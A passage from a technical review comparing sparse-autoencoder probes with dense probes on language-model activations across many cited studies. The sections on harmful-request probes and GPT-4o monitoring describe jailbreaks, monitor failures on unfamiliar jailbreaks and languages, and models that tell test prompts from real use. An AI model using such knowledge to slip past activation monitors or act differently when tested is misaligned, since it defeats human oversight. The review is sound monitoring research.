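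A dictionary fixed in advance also helps with questions nobody has asked yet. Suppose a researcher stores a record of every token, at 7 bits per number. Storing one probe score per concept takes less space than the 1,103-bit sparse code for up to 157 concepts. But the sparse code may be useful for a concept that someone thinks of later, and the scores won't be. A coarsely rounded dense activation has the same advantage and takes about as much space at equal error.

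The other addition is a set of parts that a person can inspect. A dense probe can borrow these parts without changing its predictions, as Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, demonstrate. They studied a small transformer trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. They fitted a linear classifier with weights $q$ and offset $b$ to the SAE's reconstructions, then rewrote its score in terms of features:

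$$q \cdot \hat{x} + b = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top q) \cdot z + (q \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + b)$$

The two sides are equal for every input, so each feature gets a weight without changing the score. The task was to identify patients whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression. Average precision, which would be about 0.062 for a random ranking, was 0.124 with the reconstructions and 0.127 with the original activations. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The SAE did not improve the prediction, but it allowed the researchers to link the prediction to features including those for anxiety, back pain and obesity.

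This breakdown can be misleading because correlated features can have large weights that cancel out. Antal and colleagues therefore grouped correlated features and showed only groups whose contributions were stable and not largely offset by the rest of the score.

### Why the top raw coordinates make a weak baseline

A common dense baseline selects the $k$ most informative raw coordinates of the activation, just as a $k$-sparse probe selects $k$ features. The result depends on how the concept's direction happens to line up with the coordinate axes. Consider a two-dimensional activation

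$$x = c\,\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} + n\,\frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, each half the time, and $n$ is unrelated normal variation with a standard deviation of 3. The two coordinates are

$$x_1 = \frac{c + n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{c - n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The sign of $x_1$ gives the right answer unless $n$ outweighs $c$, so it is correct with probability $\Phi(1/3)$, or about 63%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second coordinate does no better. The sign of their sum classifies every case correctly, because the unrelated variation cancels to leave $x_1 + x_2 = \sqrt{2}\,c$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the activation into $(c, n)$, and the first coordinate is then enough.

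| Angle between the concept and the nearest axis | Accuracy, best single coordinate | Accuracy, both coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 63% | 100% |
| 30° | 72% | 100% |
| 15° | 89% | 100% |
| 0° | 100% | 100% |

The activation carries 1 bit about the concept in every row, but a researcher who looked only at single coordinates would conclude that the concept was hard to read at 45 degrees and trivial to read at 0 degrees.

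The problem is worse in higher dimensions. Suppose that a concept has a random direction among GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that the two classes are four standard deviations apart along it, and that the unrelated variation is equal in all directions. A probe on the $k$ coordinates most closely aligned with the concept would then have these AUCs:

| Coordinates kept | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
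| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

With the right rotation, one coordinate would reach 0.998. A researcher should therefore expect raw coordinates to do well in large numbers and badly in small ones for any concept that is not aligned with an axis, even if a single direction represents it perfectly.

### Are a language model's coordinates arbitrary?

In theory, the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and writes to it through another, $W_{\text{out}}$. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, anyone can rotate the stream by a matrix $Q$ and compensate in the weights:

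$$\tilde{x} = Qx, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}} Q^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{out}} = Q\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The layer then receives the same input as before, $\tilde{W}_{\text{in}} \tilde{x} = W_{\text{in}} x$, and its output is already rotated. The exception is LayerNorm, the normalisation step in models such as GPT-2, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ differently from the others.

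Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and a normalisation step that does not depend on the axes. Applying a random rotation to the whole model raised its loss by much less than the variation between training runs.

Trained models nevertheless favour their own axes to some extent. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the coordinates, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. It should be about 3 if a representation has no preferred axes. In the trained model it was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. After ruling out normalisation and rounding errors as causes, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis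 in transformer*, a LessWrong post, supports this with a 12-million-parameter model that developed no preferred axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a smaller matrix-fitting problem, rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change gradient descent's.

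A model's preferred axes may not be meaningful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would, but applying a single rotation raised the variance explained to between 85% and 99%. A concept that takes three coordinates to represent in one copy might therefore take thirty in another.

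Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) present evidence on the other side in *The Signs Were Always There*. They fed isolated words to Gemma 3 4B and, for each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, looked for a single coordinate whose sign identifies it. The best coordinate for each concept scored 0.877 on average, where 0.5 is guessing. Choosing the best of thousands of coordinates inflates this figure, but random sets of 50 words rarely scored above 0.631. Repeating the search after a random rotation would show how much of the result depends on the model's own axes. Isolated words are also an easy case, since in running text about 42% of the coordinates no longer had the sign expected for their concept.

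### Probes that depend on the axes

A dense probe can avoid the problem if its fitting procedure gives the same predictions after any rotation of the activations. Ng (2004) proves in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that logistic regression has this property with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Rotating both the activations and the weights changes neither $w \cdot x$ nor the length of $w$, so the best weights for the rotated data are the old ones, rotated.

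An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, changes when the coordinates are rotated. In the two-dimensional example, a weight vector of length 1 along the concept has an L1 norm of 1.41 in the original coordinates and 1 after the rotation. In 768 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of about 22. The penalty therefore favours concepts that lie along an axis. Ng notes that most feature-selection methods also depend on the axes. Even an L2 probe depends on them if each coordinate is scaled to unit variance before fitting, which is routine in many pipelines.

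This dependence is useful if the axes are good. Ng proves that with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method unaffected by rotation, there are problems with a single relevant input where the number of examples needed grows at least linearly. In a simulation with one relevant input and 100 examples, the L1 probe still had very low error with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 probe's error quickly approached 50% as inputs were added.

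This suggests that if an SAE gives a concept its own feature, a sparse probe on the code may need far fewer labels than a dense L2 probe, even though the two are equally accurate with plenty of labels. If the concept is spread over many features, the advantage shrinks or disappears. However, Ng's linear bound is for the worst case, and dense probes can learn quickly when the classes are well separated relative to the overall spread of the data.

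### Raw coordinates in RAGLens

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to detect hallucinations in answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the documents or adds unsupported details. The detector, RAGLens, encodes every token of the answer and records each feature's highest value. It ranks the features by their estimated mutual information with the hallucination label, keeps about 1,000, and fits a generalised additive model, which learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results. On Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.841 on the RAGTruth dataset and 0.876 on Dolly.

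To test whether the SAE mattered, Xiong and colleagues replaced its features with the model's raw coordinates and kept the same ranking and classifier. With many features or coordinates, the two versions performed about equally well. As the number fell, performance dropped faster with raw coordinates, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval, two datasets that each cover a single type of task.

This is good evidence that the SAE concentrates the hallucination signal in fewer entries than the model's own axes do. It does not show that the dense activation needs many numbers, because projecting it onto a fitted direction would give a single number, and the test did not include that comparison. Other changes of axes might also have concentrated the signal, so the result may not be specific to SAEs. The ranking also had 32 times as many SAE features to choose from as coordinates, about 131,000 compared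 with 4,096.

A larger pool of directions helps even if they are random, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, the best raw coordinate has an AUC of 0.63, while the best of 24,576 random directions would have an AUC of 0.67.

The benefit may also come from the learned directions more than from sparsity. In another test, on Llama 3.2 1B, Xiong and colleagues used dense feature values, taken before the activation function sets most of them to zero. These gave a balanced accuracy of 0.781 on RAGTruth and 0.687 on TofuEval, compared with 0.761 and 0.564 for the sparse values.

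SAPLMA, an earlier detector that trains a classifier on internal states, had an AUC of 0.711 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.841 for RAGLens with the same model. If many raw coordinates do about as well as SAE features in the RAGLens pipeline, much of this gap probably comes from how RAGLens reads, selects and combines its inputs.

### Principal components, random directions and other dictionaries

Principal components are the obvious alternative axes, since they depend on the data and not on the model's coordinates, but the result depends on how they are chosen. In the two-dimensional example, the unrelated variation accounts for 90% of the variance, so choosing the component with the most variance selects one that contains no information about the concept and gives 50% accuracy. Ranking the components by how well they separate the classes would select the second, which gives 100% accuracy.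 This works only because the two variances differ. If the unrelated variation also had a standard deviation of 1, every direction would have the same variance, and principal component analysis could not identify the concept's direction.

Antal and colleagues compared several alternatives on their medical model. For each unit (a feature, coordinate or direction), they searched for a simple rule that predicts when it is active, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". They scored the rules on new patients with a weighted correlation that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing.

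| Representation | Median rule score | Variance unexplained | Active units per token and layer | Units scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.699 | 0.002 | 18.3 | 7,167 |
| Raw coordinates above a threshold | 0.751 | 0.809 | 14.0 | 1,024 |
| Principal components above a threshold | 0.636 | 0.786 | 14.1 | 1,024 |
| Random directions, largest values | 0.220 | 0.672 | 14.0 | 3,236 |
| Another learned dictionary, largest values | 0.300 | 0.075 | 14.0 | 8,184 |

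Raw coordinates had the highest median rule score but the worst reconstruction. The poor reconstruction follows almost directly from the design. If a token's 256 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, keeping only the 14 largest would leave about 70% of the variance unexplained. That figure is weak evidence about whether the remaining coordinates are informative about any given diagnosis.

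The medians also describe sets of very different sizes. More than 3,500 SAE features scored 0.699 or higher, over three times the total number of units in the raw-coordinate comparison. The SAE's median also depends on its mix of features. Its 2,037 features for a single diagnosis had a median of 1.00, while those that depend on earlier diagnoses and their timing had a median of 0.32.

The SAE used about four more active units than its competitors, and Antal and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show that the SAE is better at equal sparsity. The extra units probably explain little of the gap in reconstruction. In a separate evaluation, the first layer's SAE used 15.1 active features and left only 0.09% of the variance unexplained.

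The principal components may have been at a bigger disadvantage. The usual method keeps the same few high-variance components for every token, which gives the best possible reconstruction from a fixed set of that size. TRAIL-UKB instead gives each component its own threshold, so low-variance components can use up part of the budget. Comparing principal components with raw coordinates is fairer, because both use the same kind of threshold and differ only in their axes. Raw coordinates had the higher rule score (0.751 against 0.636), which is a further hint that a trained model's axes are not completely arbitrary.

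Random directions are most useful as a control for dictionary size. On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features, alongside versions with the encoder or decoder directions frozen at their random initial values. All versions had the same training data, settings and starting weights. With about 225 active features, the best single feature had an accuracy of 0.70 in the trained SAE, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. The frozen encoder is the better control because a probe on the code doesn't use the decoder. If guessing scores 0.50, random encoder directions with learned thresholds achieved three-quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

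A dictionary can also come from the model's weights. Nalagatla and colleagues built one from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores. Each entry is a set of raw coordinates, typically dozens, each with an expected sign. They compared 16,000 of these entries with a trained SAE of almost the same width on four text-classification datasets.

| Entries given to the probe | Trained SAE | Sign dictionary |
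|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The SAE had an advantage only for small sets, where an SAE should help most. This baseline is harder to beat than single raw coordinates because each of its entries combines many coordinates. It also required no training text.

### Matching budgets

No comparison can hold everything equal, so the choice should follow from the question.

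| Held equal | Question the comparison answers | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates or features kept | Does the concept need fewer entries on one set of axes than on another? | The number of candidates, and the bits per entry |
| Bits, including addresses where needed | Which code preserves more about the concept in the same space? | How easily a person can interpret the entries |
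| Labels, including those used for selection | Which representation allows a probe to learn the concept from fewer examples? | The unlabelled text used to train the dictionary |
| Unlabelled data | Does an SAE get more out of the same text than principal components or another dictionary do? | Computing time and dictionary width |
| Tokens read | Does the advantage come from the representation or from reading more of the text? | The rule for combining tokens |
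| Tuning effort | Would the baseline catch up if researchers tried as many settings for it? | The quality of the settings available to each method |

Whether a sparse code is more compact than a dense baseline depends on what is counted. In the GPT-2 failure experiment, a probe on 50 SAE features did almost as well as the dense probe, which used all 768 coordinates. The SAE probe therefore needs far fewer entries of its representation. But a researcher who only wants to predict this one failure could store the dense probe's single score instead of 50 feature values, which requires far less storage.

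RAGLens takes the maximum over all the tokens in an answer, so a dense probe on only the last token would differ from it in the amount of text used as well as in the representation. Taking the maximum for both methods removes the difference in text, but researchers disagree about whether doing so is fair to dense activations.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of representation. Nalagatla and colleagues subtract an average activation from each activation before reading the signs. On two of their datasets, the sign dictionary with one entry trailed the SAE by 0.059 when the average came from isolated words and by 0.018 when it came from running text. The dictionary, data and probe were the same in both cases.

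Experiments that edit activations need to match the size of the edit as well. Nalagatla and colleagues removed the entries associated with one class of text and measured how much more accuracy fell for that class than for the others. A larger edit can produce a larger difference, so they rescaled the sign dictionary's edits to remove the same fraction of each activation as the SAE's edits, between 0.4% and 2.4%. The SAE was more selective when they removed one or two entries, the two methods were about equally selective at 5 to 20, and the sign dictionary was more selective at 50.

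## Experiments comparing dense and sparse probes

In most direct comparisons, probes on SAE features score slightly below dense probes on the same activations, and they usually fall further behind when the test texts differ from the training texts. The main exceptions are methods that combine features over all the tokens of a text. Researchers disagree about how much of these methods' advantage is due to the SAE.

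### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who probed layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests at layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They probed only the last token of each text. For the dense activation they tried five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours (which labels a text like the training texts with the most similar activations), XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and small neural networks. For the sparse code they used only logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between classes. The Gemma SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

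Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had the five dense methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on separate test texts, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

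Adding an option can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy. Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 for the best dense probe and 0.88 for the SAE probe, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The SAE probe then scores higher on validation about 24% of the time, which lowers the average test AUC from 0.90 to 0.895. The procedure therefore slightly penalizes a method that is often nearly as good as the alternatives. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the test scores of the best SAE and dense probes directly, the SAE probes still did worse.

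The researchers used layer 20 because the dense methods did best there. This could favor the dense methods, since a concept might have a clean feature at another layer. But they also used test scores to choose $k$ and the SAEs, which gives the SAE probes a small advantage. The results on Llama were similar, except on a few datasets where SAE probes brought clear gains.

Among the Gemma SAEs, width made little difference, but those with more active features gave better probes. Fereidouni and colleagues found that individual features are more informative on average in sparser SAEs. The two results are compatible, because a probe on 16 or 128 features can combine many weak ones.

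### Few labels, unequal classes and wrong labels

SAE probes have little room to help on large, balanced datasets. Ng's theorem suggests that they should do better when labels are scarce, because a sparse probe needs few examples if one feature matches the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 2 to 1,024 training texts, and also varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. With the smallest training sets, many methods had perfect validation scores and ties were broken in favour of the SAE probe, so those results are close to a direct comparison between the SAE probe and the other methods.

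Part of the explanation may be that choosing the features also takes labels. Ten labels are often too few to find a dedicated feature, even if one exists. In the earlier calculation with pure noise, the effect size of a useless feature would have a standard deviation of 0.63 with five positive and five negative texts. Among 16,384 such features, the largest chance effect would be about 2.6, nearly as large as that of the keys feature in the GPT-2 failure audit. With 512 texts in each class, the largest chance effect would be about 0.26. A dictionary of a million features makes the problem slightly worse.

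In practice, often only one class is scarce. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have three examples of it and thousands of ordinary outputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained 13 kinds of probe, dense and sparse, on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. For the five best probes, keeping all the legitimate emails raised the AUC by 0.045 on average compared with using equal numbers of each, but keeping them all made no difference with 50 to 150 spam emails.

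The noise calculation supports the same conclusion. With five positive and 1,750 negative texts, the standard deviation falls from 0.63 to 0.45, and almost all of the remaining noise comes from the few positive texts. Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave their SAE probes 1,024 features, so their results do not show that a few features are enough. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they got better results from an SAE with more active features. An SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 408 did better than one with about 262,000 features and an L0 of 259.

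To test the effect of wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random. The flips also corrupted the validation labels, so they compared dense logistic regression directly with a 128-feature probe instead of using validation to select a method. The dense probe did better on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues also studied real labelling errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature of the million-feature SAE fires on ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They had three large language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority label more often than a 128-feature probe did, and the 128-feature probe matched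 it more often than the dense probe did.

Over the whole set, however, all three classifiers and CoLA's own labels agreed with the models about equally often. The single feature must therefore have done worse on the other 75% of sentences. For example, a classifier that is 75% accurate overall and gets 40% of the mislabelled sentences right gets only 87% of the rest right, while CoLA's labels are right on all of the rest by definition. The feature seems to depend less on CoLA's labelling mistakes, but it did not classify grammaticality more accurately overall.

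### A feature that works only in English

A probe may also have to handle texts unlike its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed eight tests of this ability that translated the texts, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, altered the form of names, or used deliberately extreme examples. Dense logistic regression generally did better than an SAE probe on these tests.

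One dataset labels texts by whether they contain the phrase "living room". The best feature has an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It responds more strongly to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 other languages, and it does not respond to the French translation at all. The table gives scores for four of the eight features with the largest differences in class means, including this one.

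| Automatic description of the feature | AUC, English validation texts | AUC, French texts |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor locations and settings | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory objects and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A feature that is always either on or off would score 0.64 if it fired on 28% of the positive French texts and none of the negative ones. The laboratory feature scored slightly higher, but the difference means little because the French test has only 300 texts.

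The researchers first suspected that the SAE probe relied on irrelevant features, such as the one for technical terms. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the French living-room texts and by 0.052 on a question-answering dataset, but did not help on a third dataset, about politicians. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of text. The more serious problem was that the SAE's best feature represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

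High scores on unchanged texts can also be misleading. A single feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic datasets, although its description concerns mathematical and programming notation. It scored 1.00 on a dataset for classifying texts as short or not, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was detecting text length. If a property as simple as length separates the classes, a one-feature probe with an AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence of a feature dedicated to the concept.

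### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied changed texts more closely. Their concept was harmful intent, where a user asks a chat model to help with something harmful. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as how many words it contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

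At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. According to the study's summary, about 20 features were enough to fit it, although in the detailed results five already closed most of the gap. Probes on these small sets of features were also nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected a probe on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns.

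They then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes have no limit on the number of features, so any loss has to come from the SAE. The table shows how far the AUC fell below the dense probe's.

| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

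The original SAE's reconstruction keeps 99.6% of the dense probe's advantage over guessing on in-distribution data, but only about 90% on out-of-distribution data. A retention figure measured on one distribution can therefore miss a substantial loss on another. The drop may occur because several directions separate the classes in the training data, and the SAE preserves enough of them to separate the classes there but loses some that also work on new jailbreaks.

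The original SAE was trained on general text formatted as user prompts, so it might have lacked features for real conversations. Fine-tuning it on chats made single features much better at detecting harmful intent, and Smith and colleagues say it closed about half the overall gap to the dense probe. For the reconstructions, fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of the loss on out-of-distribution data. A new SAE trained entirely on chats did about as well as the fine-tuned one.

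Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions or represent them badly. Its features may also capture accidental patterns as well as they capture the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favour the signal. The reconstruction results support missing or distorted directions as an explanation, since a probe that can use the whole reconstruction has the same problem, but they do not rule out the others.

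*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found a concept with no obvious feature of its own, this time in a newer and much smaller model, Gemma 3 1B. A dense probe distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use, but no SAE feature's direction had a cosine above 0.20 with the probe's direction. For comparison, the best of 16,000 random directions in the model's 1,152 dimensions would reach about 0.12. Most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting. The low cosine alone is weak evidence that the concept lacks a feature, because a dense probe's direction also has to cancel unrelated variation and so need not match the concept's own direction.

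### The dispute over pooling

All the probes in the main tests by Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from a single token. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported better results for SAE features by using every token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They represented each prompt by each feature's highest value across its tokens, a method called max-pooling. On test prompts written by a language model, max-pooled features did as well as or slightly better than dense activations. On prompts written by people, dense activations did slightly better in an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, and using only the last token worked better than max-pooling in an experiment on a smaller model.

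The features also did better than dense activations on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. This contrasts with the living-room result, but that result concerned a single feature, while this classifier could combine many, including features that respond to different languages. Bricken and colleagues had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which improved its results on every dataset except the human-written one. They described the work as preliminary.

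Max-pooling suits SAE features because a feature's highest value indicates whether the corresponding property appeared anywhere in the text. The highest value of a raw coordinate has no such meaning, since it depends on the model's choice of axes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooled raw coordinates worked poorly, so they wanted a dense method that could also read the whole text. They chose attention pooling, which learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

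$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $v$ reads the concept from it. Rotating the activations, along with $q$ and $v$, leaves the score unchanged. The share of datasets on which an SAE probe won depended on the rules:

| Dense probes read | SAE probes read | SAE wins |
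|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| The last token | All tokens, max-pooled | 19.6% |
| The last token or all tokens, whichever does better on validation | The last token or all tokens, whichever does better on validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent wins for max-pooling came from comparing a method that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token. However, the percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets listed in the paper's detailed results, although the paper describes a random sample of 60. On 21 of the 46, the last-token dense probe already has an AUC of at least 0.99, so other methods have almost no room to improve on it.

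The differences are larger on the harder datasets. For hate speech, the AUC was 0.722 with the last-token dense probe, 0.788 with the best of six SAE probes and 0.812 with attention pooling. For recognising places in Manhattan, the corresponding AUCs were 0.780, 0.805 and 0.872. For tweets that express happiness, the best SAE probe (0.853) and attention pooling (0.851) were nearly equal, and both were well above the last-token dense probe (0.787). Much of the benefit therefore comes from reading more tokens, though max-pooled SAE features are a competitive way to do this.

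Max-pooling also weakens the argument that the sparse code is compact. Bricken and colleagues note that it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does. For the GPT-2 SAE, which has 65 active features per token, a hundredfold increase would mean using about 6,500 active features to describe a text, compared with 768 coordinates in one dense activation.

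Bricken and colleagues also found that the SAE's residual, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, could classify the prompts about as well as the features or the full activation. They suspect this is due to shrinkage, which leaves part of every active feature's strength in the residual ($\lambda/2$ in the earlier one-feature example), enough to tell whether the concept is present. The same information can therefore be in both the code and the residual.

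### Monitoring GPT-4o

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) found more favourable results for SAEs on a much larger model, GPT-4o. They probed it for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had 512,000 features, with 64 active per token, and its probes used the 1,000 features whose means differed most between classes.

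Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than dense last-token probes, except on film reviews with few training examples. Reading only the last token worked best for the reviews, probably because GPT-4o's activations there represent the sentiment of the whole review. Max-pooling the raw coordinates made the dense probe worse. Tillman and Mossing did not test whether a dense probe that reads every token through attention pooling would do as well as the SAE probes.

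They tested another way to strengthen the dense probe. They added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probed the question's last token. This lets the model gather the relevant information in one place before the probe reads it. This method performed best when labels were scarce and about as well as the SAE probe when they were plentiful, but processing the question takes extra computation. Combining the method with the SAE gave no substantial gain.

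Results were mixed when probes were tested on different kinds of text from their training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English and tested them on other languages, and also trained probes on multi-turn conversations and tested them on single messages. In two of these four cases, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse on the new texts than a dense probe with the same score on the familiar kind. The clearest failures occurred between English and other languages.

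Tillman and Mossing also tested probes on the values the encoder computes before the TopK step, reasoning that TopK destroys information by setting all but 64 of the 512,000 values to zero. With max-pooling, skipping TopK made no substantial difference. On film reviews, a last-token probe on the earlier values was competitive with the dense probe and better than one on the sparse code.

That last result has a simple explanation. If $u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ is the list of values before the TopK step, then for any probe weights $w$,

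$$w \cdot u = (W_{\text{enc}}^\top w) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

A linear probe on $u$ is therefore a linear probe on the dense activation, written in different coordinates. Choosing 1,000 of the values and penalising their weights can affect which direction the probe learns, but the probe no longer uses a sparse code. Its good performance is evidence that the encoder's directions are useful, as in the RAGLens experiment with dense feature values, but is not evidence that sparsity helps. The argument does not apply after max-pooling, since taking a maximum over tokens is not linear.

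The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology firm Rakuten to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes did. This is a clearer success on changed data, and the reverse of the harmful-intent result. Personal information may be easier to detect because it consists of recognisable items in particular places, whereas harmful intent depends on what the whole request is for.

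### When the true features are known

A language model's concepts may not be directions, and an SAE could fail because it assumes they are. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this uncertainty by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some features are more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. By the rough formula from the earlier FISTA tests, an ideal decoder that knows the true directions would need about 420 dimensions, so 768 are more than enough.

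The researchers trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features. They paired each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction it matched best and treated any value above zero as a prediction that the true feature was active. The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had a mean F1 of about 0.88. Dense logistic regression, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common true features, had a mean F1 of 0.974. Its mean AUC was 0.9999. For rare features, AUC can be nearly perfect even when a probe makes noticeable errors in its yes-or-no predictions, because AUC only measures how often the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

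The gap of about 0.09 shows that current SAEs have trouble even when every concept is a direction, but it is not a fair comparison of dense and sparse probes. The dense probes learned from labels, while the SAE features used no labels and a fixed cut-off of zero. A one-feature probe would at least fit its own cut-off. The two averages also cover different sets of true features. The SAEs had only a quarter as many features as the data, which makes them more likely to merge concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they believe real SAEs always have fewer features than a language model has concepts.

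As L0, the number of active features, rose from 15 to 45, SAE features missed fewer cases but produced more false alarms. This may help explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with a higher L0. A probe that combines 128 features can learn to offset some of the false alarms, but it cannot recover a signal that the encoder has set to zero.

### Binarised features and better SAEs

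One reply to the negative results is that researchers have not used the sparse code in the best way. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) added up each feature's values over all tokens, converted the totals to ones and zeros using a threshold, and trained logistic regression on the entire dictionary. This method did better than both a probe on the model's hidden states and a classifier that only counts words. Keeping just the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token sometimes did slightly better still.

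Kantamneni and colleagues object that the dense probes in this comparison read only one token. When they binarised their max-pooled features at the same threshold of 1, the results got worse. They used 128 selected features and maximum values instead of the full dictionary and totals, so this was not an exact replication. A classifier that uses the full dictionary can show good retention, but it does not show that a few features hold the concept.

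Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that future SAEs will do better.

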